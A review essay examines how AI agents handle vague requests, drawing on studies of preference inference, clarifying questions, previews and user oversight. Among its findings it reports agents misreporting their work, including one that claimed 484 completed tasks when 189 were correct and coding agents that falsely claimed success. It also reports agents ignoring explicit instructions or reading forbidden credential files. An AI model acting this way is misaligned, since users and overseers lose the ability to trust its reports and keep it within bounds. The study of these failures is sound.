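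Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5, at 12%, did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all.

They propose a remedy that considers how the user would have worded her request. If $q$ is the request, $m$ the stored memory and $i$ a possible intent, then

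$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's history alone suggests a 60% chance she wants lively music and a 40% chance she wants calm music. She would ask for "something to help me sleep" perhaps 2% of the time if she wanted lively music, and 50% of the time if she wanted calm music. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.012 for lively and 0.2 for calm, so if she makes that request, the chance she wants calm music is about 94%. The actual method has a language model rank the possible intents on each factor and adds the ranks, because the model can't estimate such probabilities directly.

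Feng and colleagues report that this approach resolved about 80% of the failures they collected from a commercial assistant. On their own test, which combined several preferences, it handled all of them correctly in only 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best alternative. They studied chat replies rather than agents that act, and their newest model was GPT-5.

### Asking first, or knowing more

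Ning and colleagues tried two ways of improving the agents' choices. One was a separate clarification phase. Before using the phone, the agent had to read the request and the history, identify what it couldn't determine from them, and ask Jordan about it.

| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 with clarification phase | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with clarification phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
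| Inferable choices right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only choices right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

When it had to look for them, Sonnet 5 could find 85% of the details it could learn only by asking. Its low recall in the main test therefore reflects a tendency to proceed without asking more than an inability to notice what is missing. But more than half of its requests were unnecessary, because they were for details that were irrelevant, that Jordan's history already settled, or that it had already asked about.

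Whether the clarification phase is worth the user's time depends on the task. The recall and precision figures imply that Sonnet 5 requested about 1.4 more pieces of information per task with the phase than without it. At the ten seconds per answer assumed earlier, this takes the user 14 seconds per task, or about a minute and a half for each additional task completed correctly. That is too much time to spend avoiding a thirty-second correction to a coffee invitation, but very little to avoid a flight on the wrong day. The estimate leaves out tasks that improved without becoming fully correct, so it somewhat understates the benefit.

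The other approach varied how much history the agent could see. With the 50 most relevant events instead of none, Qwen3.8-27B's share of correct inferable choices rose from 35% to 63%, and the full history brought no further gain. Ask-only choices hardly improved, and Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. Agents that knew more about Jordan asked fewer needless questions but got no better at recognizing what they still needed to ask. A long history may make a guess look well founded, since someone who has often booked for two might want a table for two again.

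Asking questions doesn't always help. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether mid-sized open models could work out a user's full goal in planning puzzles when given only part of it. No model asked anything unprompted. When the models had to ask questions first, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers rose from 13% to 42% in a block-stacking puzzle, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 52% to 37% in a puzzle about exploration rovers.

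After the exchange, Qwen3.5-27B more often added goals the user didn't have. The language model playing the user also gave some wrong or misleading answers. These puzzles are very different from everyday errands, but real users can also answer carelessly, and agents can read too much into users' answers.

### Having the information and using it

Agents sometimes fail even when they have the information they need. On *AppWorld-UL*, GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when Chen and colleagues put the missing facts in its prompt, and 41.8% when it had to ask for them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a looser score that doesn't check whether the agent asked the necessary questions. When the simulated user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 completed only 12.8%, so it could seldom do without the facts.

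Information made much less difference in *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a series of errands for each of 56 invented users. The errands involve deliveries, shops and restaurants, and travel. The users have more than 2,000 preferences between them, some of which change from one errand to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with an average success rate of 50.3% over four attempts at each task. It succeeded at least once on 66.4% of the tasks but all four times on only 33.7%, so a user who repeated an errand couldn't count on getting the same result.

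When Chen and colleagues supplied the users' true preferences, the Claude models averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. The contrast with *AppWorld-UL* probably comes from the kind of information supplied. "Attach the note about workout motivation" settles a choice outright, while an agent has to check an aversion to spicy food against every dish and weigh it with the user's other preferences.

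Some *VitaBench 2.0* tasks also depend on circumstances that the agent has to discover by asking or looking around. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on tasks that required only personalization. The best-scoring setup kept each user's full history in context, but an assistant can't do that with years of events. When Opus 4.6 had to rely on its own notes instead, its average fell from 50.3% to 45.4%.

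### Acting unasked, and acting in the right manner

Several companies now sell assistants that act without a request. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this behavior on a simulated Android phone. In 64 of its 192 tasks, the agent sees only the time, the place, the phone's screen and the user's past activity, and must decide whether to act, propose something or stay silent. For instance, ordering coffee when a user arrives at the office in the morning may suit one person but not another.

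Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent overall, failed 20 of the tasks in which the user hadn't asked for anything. In 12 of them it stepped in when it should have stayed out, and in 4 it did nothing when it should have helped. It also failed 48 of the 86 tasks with vague requests, 32 of them because it hadn't clarified enough with the user. The same model can therefore act too readily without a request and still ask too little about a vague one. Asking more questions would not be enough to fix the failures on vague requests, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions on those tasks and completed fewer of them.

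Users also have preferences about how an assistant works with them, such as how often it asks for confirmation. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) defines 31 such preferences and tests agents with simulated users who express them indirectly during tool-use tasks. Agents matched these preferences 18.5% better on average, with scores rising from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, when they were given a sample of the user's earlier interactions and told to infer her preferences from it. The comparison group had neither the sample nor the instructions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

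### How far the scores carry over to real errands

A language model plays the user in all these tests of acting agents. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of Jordan's answers by hand and found no fault in 86, and Chen and colleagues found only 4 wrong answers out of 312 on *AppWorld-UL*. The simulators therefore mostly followed their instructions, but people might respond differently. A real user might mention the number of guests when the agent asks only for the time, which would make the task easier. She might also ignore the third question, or say she doesn't mind and then dislike the result.

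iPrefBench also tests only one persona, Jordan. In *KnowU-Bench*, Seed 2.0 Pro's average score ranged from 71.3% for a researcher to 48.5% for a grandmother, so another persona could have changed the iPrefBench results considerably. With 130 tasks, a success rate near 48% has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points either way, so the middle of the ranking could easily change.

The designers decided where the gaps were, which probably biases the scores in both directions. Where Jordan's history gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, reviewers changed the data until the preference was clear. Real calendars are messier, so agents may infer less well from them. Reviewers also avoided the apps' defaults, as mentioned earlier, which probably lowers the scores. Every item on the checklist counts equally, so an agent that overlooks a bar seat fails the task, as does one that books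 the wrong dates, though many people would hardly notice where they sat.

Language models also did much of the grading. In iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 played Jordan, judged the results and was one of the agents under test. It agreed with human graders on 97% of task outcomes in a sample of 100 runs, and with a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 96.4% of all outcomes, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the main findings. The evidence for *PrefIx*'s grading is weaker. Its four judges were the same four models it tested, and Li and colleagues compared their judgments with those of only five volunteers, who rated 20 interactions.

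By December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer models than the ones scored here, and iPrefBench included no OpenAI model. Newer models may well score higher, though in *VitaBench 2.0* the stronger models mainly made fewer mistakes with tools and still struggled with preferences. A company might not need a new model to change how often its assistant asks, since adding a step before acting more than tripled Sonnet 5's recall.

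## Confirming, previewing and correcting

Before acting, an assistant can ask the user questions, or it can make its best guess, show her the result and let her object.

### Why objecting is easier than specifying

A user can judge a finished invitation by looking at it, without having to think in advance of every detail that could go wrong. She can reject a curt draft even if she doesn't know what makes it curt. A proposal can also bring out wishes she didn't know she had, because people form some of their preferences while choosing. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer et al., 2024) describes a participant who said they took the first time when all the required people were free, but who refused that time when it was 5 p.m., having started work at 7 a.m.

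The earlier illustration shows how much time a preview can save. The coffee request left open eight details, the assistant got each one wrong a tenth of the time, and each error took thirty seconds to fix. Let $k$ be the time the user needs to read a draft, $n$ the number of open details, $r$ the share of the errors she catches and $f$ the time she needs to fix one in the draft. With $q$ and $L$ as before, the expected cost to her is

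$$k + nq\,[\,rf + (1-r)L\,]$$

If she reads the draft in eight seconds, catches 70% of the errors and fixes each in five seconds, the total is 18 seconds. Letting the assistant send the invitation unseen would take her 24 seconds on average, and stating all eight details would take 40. With these invented figures, previewing the draft saves time over sending it unseen if she catches more than 40% of the errors.

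Proposals save less time when the assistant's guesses are poor. If the user would accept three in ten free slots, an assistant that proposes them at random needs about three attempts on average. If she would accept only one in twenty, it needs twenty. An assistant should make it easy to add a reason when rejecting a slot, because "no" rules out only that slot, while "no, it has to be before the budget meeting" rules out every slot after that meeting.

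### Six designs

| Design | What the user sees | What it costs her | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable draft | The message to Dana, with its time, place and wording | Reading every draft | Anything the message can't show, such as Dana's only break that day |
| Tentative hold | A provisional entry in her own calendar | A slot that colleagues can't book in the meantime | A wrong café or a curt message |
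| Contrasting options | Tuesday at ten near Dana's office, or Wednesday at three halfway | Comparing them | A better option that the assistant left out |
| Pause at her own choices | A question when two cafés fit equally well | An interruption, and a delay if she is away | Choices that the assistant doesn't recognize as hers |
| Standing rule | An offer to avoid early coffees in future, after she moves one | Deciding how far the rule should reach | Occasions when an early coffee would be best |
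| Undo | A notice that the invitation went out, with a button to cancel it | Almost nothing if the invitation was right | Errors she doesn't notice, and anything Dana has already read |

A hold is most useful while the user waits for someone else to reply. If the assistant offers Dana three half-hour slots and holds them all, a thirty-minute coffee blocks an hour and a half of the user's calendar. If it holds none, another meeting may take the slot Dana picks. Holds that expire after a day are a reasonable compromise.

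### Paying other people to check

Microsoft's Calendar.help spared users most of the checking by giving it to paid workers. A user copied an assistant called Cal into an email thread, and Cal sent the other person a list of free times from the user's calendar, collected the reply and issued the invitation (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017).

Cal handled requests in three tiers. Software attempted small steps, such as deciding whether an email was about a new meeting. If its confidence was low, or if nobody had automated that step, a worker completed it on a simple form. If the worker couldn't, or if something happened that the script didn't cover, a trained scheduler took over the whole request.

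In the last field test, in 2016, 178 people delegated 1,894 meetings and Cal arranged 1,626 of them. About 39% of requests never needed a trained scheduler, though people still did many of the small steps. These requests took 2.6 minutes of work on average, and the others took 19.3. The average across all requests was nearly 13 minutes, while one user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting. The comparison is rough, because the harder requests would probably have taken the user longer too.

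Most problems came from the other people involved. Requests reached a trained scheduler because someone sent several replies or an unexpected one (32%), because no proposed time suited everyone (27%) or because someone didn't answer (26%), with some overlap. A preview of the first email would have prevented few of these problems, and it would not have covered later messages. One job candidate complained to a recruiter that Cal was too pushy in following up.

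Calendar.help also used confirmation to make weak automation useful. Simple rules applied to each request identified the right length for 62% of 994 meetings and the right time for 39%. This was too inaccurate to act on, but a worker could approve or reject each suggestion faster than she could find the answer herself, and her decisions could serve as training data. The developers also tested software that read invitees' replies. It classified 87.8% of time options correctly, but got every option right in only 73.2% of replies.

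### Revising a proposal in conversation

MeetMate, a prototype that Lawless and colleagues built at Microsoft, let the user correct proposals by chat. The researchers first had 64 employees of a large technology company keep diaries of meetings they scheduled, 114 in all. They found that 57% of the opening requests lacked a meeting length, 28% lacked a time frame and 4% didn't say who should attend. MeetMate therefore began with a form for the attendees and the length, then suggested a time.

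The user replied in ordinary language, and a language model turned each condition into a short program that returned 1 if a candidate time met it and 0 if not. A solver then looked for the time $t$ with the highest score:

$$S(t) = \sum_i w_i f_i(t)$$

$f_i$ is the program for condition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. MeetMate kept the conditions in order of priority and set the weights so that it satisfied more important conditions first. For three conditions, weights of 4, 2 and 1 do this. Suppose the user wants coffee before the budget meeting, after 9 a.m. and not on Tuesday, in that order of priority. Tuesday at 10 scores 6 and Wednesday at 8:30 scores 5. If she replies that avoiding Tuesday matters more than avoiding an early start, the last two conditions swap places, so Wednesday scores 6 and Tuesday scores 5.

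Lawless and colleagues call these conditions constraints, but the solver breaks any of them if it has to. MeetMate may therefore suggest coffee after the budget meeting if no earlier slot is free.

Ten people then used MeetMate to schedule meetings for an invented company. The researchers made most of the tasks hard to see how people would react, so they report no success rate. Seven of the ten preferred several suggestions to one, and some wanted suggestions that differed in a useful way, such as an earlier time without one colleague or a later time with everybody. Variety also raises the chance that at least one suggestion is acceptable. If each suggestion has a 30% chance of being acceptable and the chances are independent, at least one of three will be acceptable 66% of the time. If one slot on an afternoon is unacceptable, other slots that afternoon probably are too, so offering three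 of them helps much less.

Small corrections went badly in chat. One participant wanted to move a suggestion from 2:45 to 3:00, but the wording was unclear and MeetMate proposed 11:00 instead. Another had to rewrite the same preference four ways. An editable draft handles such cases better because the user can change the time directly.

The language model made 14 errors during the sessions. In six, it wrote faulty code, once accepting only times before 11 a.m. when the participant had asked for times after 11. In two others, it defined a term differently from the participant, for instance by counting a meeting that ended after noon as an afternoon meeting. Participants could see that a suggestion was wrong but not why, and one invented a theory of MeetMate's reasoning to explain a faulty 24-hour limit. A list of the conditions in plain English would have exposed a missing condition, but not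 the reversed one, because the list would have said "after 11 a.m." while the code did the opposite.

### Pausing when the choice belongs to the user

Users who see only a preview of the final result may not realize that they had a choice. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied four blind or low-vision people for a week as they used an agent that operated websites for them. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but it completed only 189 correctly. It plainly failed at 113. In the other 182, it decided something the user had left open, by keeping a default or picking arbitrarily among options that fitted the request.

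For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavors had the same lowest price, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning the rest. Later interviews about a sample of tasks showed that participants had been unaware of the other options in 95% of the cases where the agent acted without clarifying what they wanted. In the formula for noticed errors, $d$ was close to zero, even though anyone could have judged these ordinary shopping errors. Sighted users would probably notice more, but they too may see only the finished cart.

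In response, Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that looks for such choices at every step. It generates questions about the request and the screen, such as whether several products fit equally well. If it finds an ambiguity, it collects the details the user needs to decide, then pauses and shows her the options with buttons or text fields. With the sparkling water, it asks about flavor once it can list the flavors and their ratings.

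Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause. Morae handled 65.6% of those correctly, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator agent. A version that looked for ambiguities only at the start handled 32.3% correctly, and one simply told to pause when preferences were unclear handled 18.0%. But on the tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded only 44.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Operator. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made.

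Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each agent. They completed an average of 5.5 with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, but Morae took longer (129 seconds versus 87). If those are times per task, participants spent about four extra minutes for each additional task they completed with Morae. The comparison gave Morae an advantage, because Peng and colleagues designed it for screen readers, while Operator streamed images of a remote browser that participants found hard to check.

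### After a mistake

A correction is more useful if it also prevents the next error. Suppose the user moves a coffee with Dana from 8:30 to 10. The user may dislike early coffees, or may just have a dentist's appointment that morning. The assistant can ask "Only this time, or always?", which takes a couple of seconds to answer, and save any resulting rule where the user can edit it.

Some of MeetMate's participants wanted it to learn from their past behavior in this way and let them adjust what it had learned. Lawless and colleagues are cautious about carrying preferences from one meeting to the next, because they change so much with context. Rules can also make their mistakes hard for the user to notice. If the assistant never proposes anything before 9 a.m., the user will not see that Wednesday at 8:30 was the best time for Dana and cannot object. An assistant could mention the rule whenever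 it excludes an otherwise excellent slot.

Undo works better for the user's own calendar than for messages, because canceling an invitation sends Dana a second message and doesn't erase the first. Email programs that offer to "undo" sending work by waiting a few seconds before they send. An assistant could wait longer, perhaps ten minutes for an invitation to coffee next week, with little inconvenience to anyone. The delay helps only if the user looks at the message in that time and sees the problem.

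### Approving without checking

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an assistant's work. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 to carry out six simulated errands, including a currency exchange, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

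Three of the six plans contained faults. Among participants who could see these plans but not edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each one to produce the right result. Participants also missed many errors when approving individual actions. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Where participants left the plan alone, approvals raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

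Editing the plan sometimes lowered the success rate. The original plan for setting an alarm was correct, and the agent succeeded for 95% of participants who had no control over it, compared with 75% of those who could edit the plan but not the actions. Editing did help with the currency exchange, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent always missed one. Success there rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Across all six errands, no group did reliably better than the others, and participants with more control found the work more demanding.

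These results may understate how well a user can check and correct an agent's handling of a coffee invitation. The plans followed a strict format in which each main step had to become one action, so an edit could break a plan for reasons unrelated to intent. The errands also weren't the participants' own, so they had to compare the agent's work with a written description rather than recognize for themselves that a café was wrong. But the results may also overstate users' ability, because the participants knew they were in a study, received a small bonus for correct results, and saw each errand only once.

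Someone who approves five invitations a day will approve 1,250 in a working year. If nearly all of them are fine, she has less and less reason to read them closely. People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, which researchers who study security warnings call *habituation*. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, she still spends eight seconds on each draft but catches only 20% of the errors. The expected time lost rises to 28 seconds, four more than if the assistant had sent the invitation without asking. If she clicks "approve" without reading, she loses less time but catches no errors. Her approvals will also mislead an assistant that learns from them, as they could have misled CAP.

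Fewer prompts would help, and so would drafts that highlight anything unusual, such as a new café or an appointment that has to move. Both depend on the assistant identifying which of its guesses are doubtful, but the models tested so far have often been overconfident.

Even a user who reads the draft carefully may accept a café she might never have chosen herself, because it is good enough and changing it takes effort. *Morae* offers some indirect evidence of this influence. Peng and colleagues measured the variety of participants' final choices by entropy, which is zero when everyone ends up with the same option. It was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with a third agent that didn't pause for choices. Variety isn't a benefit in itself, but participants also made more choices that matched their preferences when Morae showed them the alternatives. This influence does little harm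 when the user is only buying a coffee, but it matters more if the company that writes the drafts also earns money from the cafés.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it precedence over its other guidance, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It treats waiting for a human during long tasks as a real drawback, and suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible so that it can keep working. It says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

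OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use good judgment when those instructions don't cover a situation. The revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. It also adds a subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care, another of the values, includes attention to relevant social norms and to everyone affected, which would include Dana.

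OpenAI's earlier texts are more specific about when to ask. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. These passages are probably still a fair guide, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new version's added examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

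The two companies' approaches lead to similar behavior for "Set up coffee with Dana next week". Under both, the assistant can assume half an hour, look up which Dana the user usually meets and put a hold in the user's calendar, because the user can easily change all of these. The invitation needs more care because it is what OpenAI calls a side effect in the real world, and its timing depends on an assumption about why the user wants to meet. If the assistant finds Thursday's budget meeting in the user's calendar, it has a reason to propose an earlier time and to show the user the draft invitation before sending it.

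Anthropic's emphasis on reversible choices is also a reason to show the user the draft. However, its clearest advice about pausing concerns destructive actions and may not apply here, since few people would call a coffee invitation destructive. Its concern about waiting suggests that the assistant should look for cafés and prepare two contrasting times while the user is away, so that she has only one message to approve when she returns.

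Neither approach determines how many needless approvals are worth accepting to avoid one mistake, and users are likely to disagree. One participant in the Morae study was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but expected others to want more pauses, and asked for a setting to control how often it intervened.

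## Are everyday requests misread more often than technical ones?

A user would want her assistant to pause most often on the tasks it misreads most. If everyday tasks expose more mis-specification than technical ones, it should pause more often when managing her calendar than when writing her code. No published study appears to have fairly tested whether everyday tasks do expose more, though several come close in some respects.

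### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the two kinds of request fairly, the same agent has to attempt both, or a difference in errors may come from the agents. The requests should leave open a similar number of details that matter to the user, because otherwise the kind with more gaps will produce more errors even if the agent fills each gap equally well. Errors must also be measured the same way, since a test suite that rejects a function for one wrong answer is stricter than a user who doesn't mind the wrong café. The people judging the results must be able to recognize mistakes in both kinds.

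Programmers could judge both kinds of request. Each would ask the same agent to run an errand and write a small script, both of which she actually needed. After sending the requests but before seeing the results, she would list every detail she cared about for each task, then check the results against her lists. She shouldn't write the lists before the requests, because that would remind her to include those details.

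Researchers have studied misread technical requests far more closely than everyday ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that clarification is often tested on software engineering because success there can be verified. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same agents on both kinds of request. Five models each attempted 150 tasks per environment with full instructions, with faulty ones, and with faulty ones plus a chance to ask. The environments included a simulated shop and a simulated science laboratory. But the shopping requests contained conflicting requirements, while the science tasks lacked a rule or a direction of comparison, so the faults were of different kinds, and no user judged the results.

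### Software requests with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 real reports of problems in open-source Python projects. A language model shortened each report, keeping its technical terms but cutting details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the problem using the full report, the short report alone, or the short report in a setting where they had to question a simulated user who had the full one. A fix succeeded if it passed the project's tests.

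Every model did worst with the short report alone, and being able to ask questions raised success by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports by asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their own rates, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The models seldom asked questions unless the prompt required it, much like the phone agents in *iPrefBench*. These models are all old now, and newer ones may ask more readily.

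Technical requests can therefore fail because a detail is missing, but the experiment doesn't show how often real ones do. The shortening removed more than people usually leave out, since real reports with gaps still tended to include code, error messages and file names. On the other hand, the 500 reports came from a larger collection that reviewers had pruned, partly to remove reports that were too vague to act on, so people who report software problems evidently leave gaps as well.

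Technical requests may have different kinds of gaps from errands. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count information as missing only if an expert couldn't produce a successful solution without it. By that standard, a coffee request that omits the user's favorite café may have no gap, since a competent secretary could arrange a good coffee without knowing it, even though the user would have preferred the favorite.

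### The same deletions in three kinds of work

*LHAW*, published in February 2026, used the same method to delete details from three sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas requires agents to combine tools from different software services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. The figures below, from Pu and colleagues, are the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three tries, averaged over four or five models.

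| Tasks | Full request | Details deleted | Deleted, but able to ask | Deletions classed as critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 47% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 31% |

Agents lost more than half of their successes on the first two sets and only a fifth on the code repairs. Part of the difference arises because fewer of the deletions in the coding tasks were critical. If the coding set had contained the same mix of deletions as MCP-Atlas, its success rate would have been about 60% instead of 73%, still 16 percentage points above MCP-Atlas. This estimate is based on the coding set's results for each type of deletion. It is rough because Pu and colleagues classed a deletion as critical when agents in their trials failed without the missing detail, so the classes partly depend on the outcome they are meant to explain.

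Without being told which file, data source or tool to use, agents still completed 78% to 91% of the coding tasks, but only 35% to 49% of the MCP-Atlas tasks. A coding agent can search the project for the right file. It may also have less need to ask the user for help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user something in 73% of its MCP-Atlas attempts, but in only 11% of its code repair attempts.

None of these sets contains personal errands. *AppWorld-UL*, which simulates email, shopping and music apps, is a closer everyday counterpart to *Ambig-SWE*, and its results look much worse. GPT-5.5 succeeded less than a third as often when the simulated user wouldn't answer as when the user did. In *Ambig-SWE*, asking improved success by at most 74%, so every model succeeded more than half as often without asking as with it.

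But this is weak evidence that agents are worse at everyday requests. Chen and colleagues made it necessary to consult the user, while the software agents could often work out what was missing by reproducing the error. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the short report, it explored the code extensively and tried several solutions. The clearest difference between the two tests is whether the missing information exists anywhere outside the user's head, and errands can involve either kind. The user's inbox may show which Dana she means, though not why she wants to see her.

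### What users report

Three sources compare technical and everyday conversations with chatbots, and in all three the technical ones went worse.

For *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 25 college students submitted 194 of their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks and reported what they had wanted and whether they got it. They reported failures in 32.0% of the conversations about coding and 11.5% of those seeking plans or advice. Anthropic's Economic Index used a random sample of a million Claude conversations from November 2025. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether requests succeeded, and the success rate was 61% for software development and 78% for personal life and everyday tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Technical help received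 2.7 good reactions for every bad one, a lower ratio than any topic except images and other media.

Differences in users' experience probably don't explain the pattern. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, people who have used Claude for at least six months have a 10% higher success rate, which their choice of tasks doesn't explain. They also have fewer personal conversations, so their experience should, if anything, make technical work look better.

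But an agent can fail without misreading the request. Claude also estimated that the software requests would take a skilled person 3.3 hours without AI, compared with 1.8 hours for the personal ones, so an agent could understand both perfectly and still fail more often at the software. In *MonitrLLM*, eight coding conversations failed. In five of them the student kept asking again without getting anything usable, so ChatGPT mainly misunderstood the request in at most three. Only three planning conversations failed at all. Each group therefore contains at most three misreadings out of about 25 conversations, too few to tell the groups apart. The students also chose which conversations to submit.

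Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, separated misreadings from other errors, but only for programming. In 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, they found 16,118 breakdowns that led the developer to object. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. An underspecified instruction contributed to 44% of the misreadings, or about one such case for every eleven sessions.

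More often, in 38% of breakdowns, the agent violated an explicit instruction from the developer. The earlier rule for deciding whether a detail is worth stating relied on the assistant always getting stated details right, but coding agents don't. If an assistant ignores one instruction in five, typing "near Dana's office" prevents fewer errors than the rule implies.

There is no similar count for errands. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 16,000 sessions with AI agents on tasks including data analysis, coding, writing and searching for information. Users asked for corrections in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message, but the results don't separate corrections by type of task.

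A high rate of correction might reflect a demanding user rather than misread requests. Tang and colleagues report that in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, developers objected to the agent's output in 41% of turns, even though 87.5% of sessions received a success rating of 50 or higher. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent meticulously. Such a user might correct an agent just as often when it drafts an invitation.

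### Errors that users can and can't see

Under the visibility reading, users notice a larger share of the assistant's errors in everyday tasks, whether or not it makes more of them there. Economists distinguish qualities of a purchase by how easily the buyer can judge them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, described *credence* qualities, which a buyer can't readily judge even after the purchase. For example, a patient who has had her appendix removed can't tell from how she feels whether the operation was necessary. Buyers can judge other qualities by inspecting or using the product, such as the color of a coat or the taste of tinned tuna.

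Arranging coffee and writing code each have qualities of both groups. The user can see that a café is on the wrong side of town, but not that Dana found the invitation presumptuous. With code, she can see that a web page has the wrong background or that a program crashes, but she may never learn that the program stores passwords carelessly.

Some misreadings of technical requests can't be seen in the finished work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 technical tasks, making the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points. Users would notice most of those failures because they wouldn't get what they asked for.

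When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. In one task, the agent had to set access permissions for a folder. If it read a forbidden file of credentials along the way, it failed on compliance even if the final permissions were correct. Somebody who checked only the permissions would miss this, so a finished result can completely hide a misread constraint. The 73-point drop isn't an estimate of how often agents upset real users, since the test held agents to rules even when the request omitted them entirely, and some owners might not mind the violations.

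Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked for clarification had received complete information, much of the unfinished work would have succeeded, but most of these violations would have remained.

Tests and compilers have the opposite effect. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run and rejects some errors, such as using a name where the program needs a number. A coding agent can run these checks itself and fix the mistake before the user sees it, though a compiler can't check whether an invitation is too curt. These fixes lower $e$, the share of details filled wrongly in the formula for noticed errors, and give the user less to complain about.

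These checks cover only what somebody thought to test, and a user has to rely on the agent's account of the rest. In 23% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by falsely claiming success. Developers caught those false reports, but the logs don't show the ones they believed or the errors they fixed by hand without telling the agent.

Nobody has measured $d$, the share of wrong fills a user notices, for both kinds of task. As a rough substitute, Anthropic's data include Claude's estimates that users could have completed 96% of the everyday requests and 82% of the software requests without help. If users could judge exactly those tasks they could do themselves, equal numbers of errors would produce only 17% more complaints about everyday tasks, whereas the invented figures at the start produced three times as many. But users who can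 write a function may not read one carefully, so the true difference could be larger.

People who can't program probably miss more technical errors. *SWE-Journey* (2026), which tests coding assistants with different types of user, notes that non-coders can't read the code they receive. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) draws on industry reports and developer surveys, and says that users often have more trouble communicating with an agent and checking its output than with incorrect code. Technical errors are therefore not easy to see even for professionals.

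### Whether users look for errors

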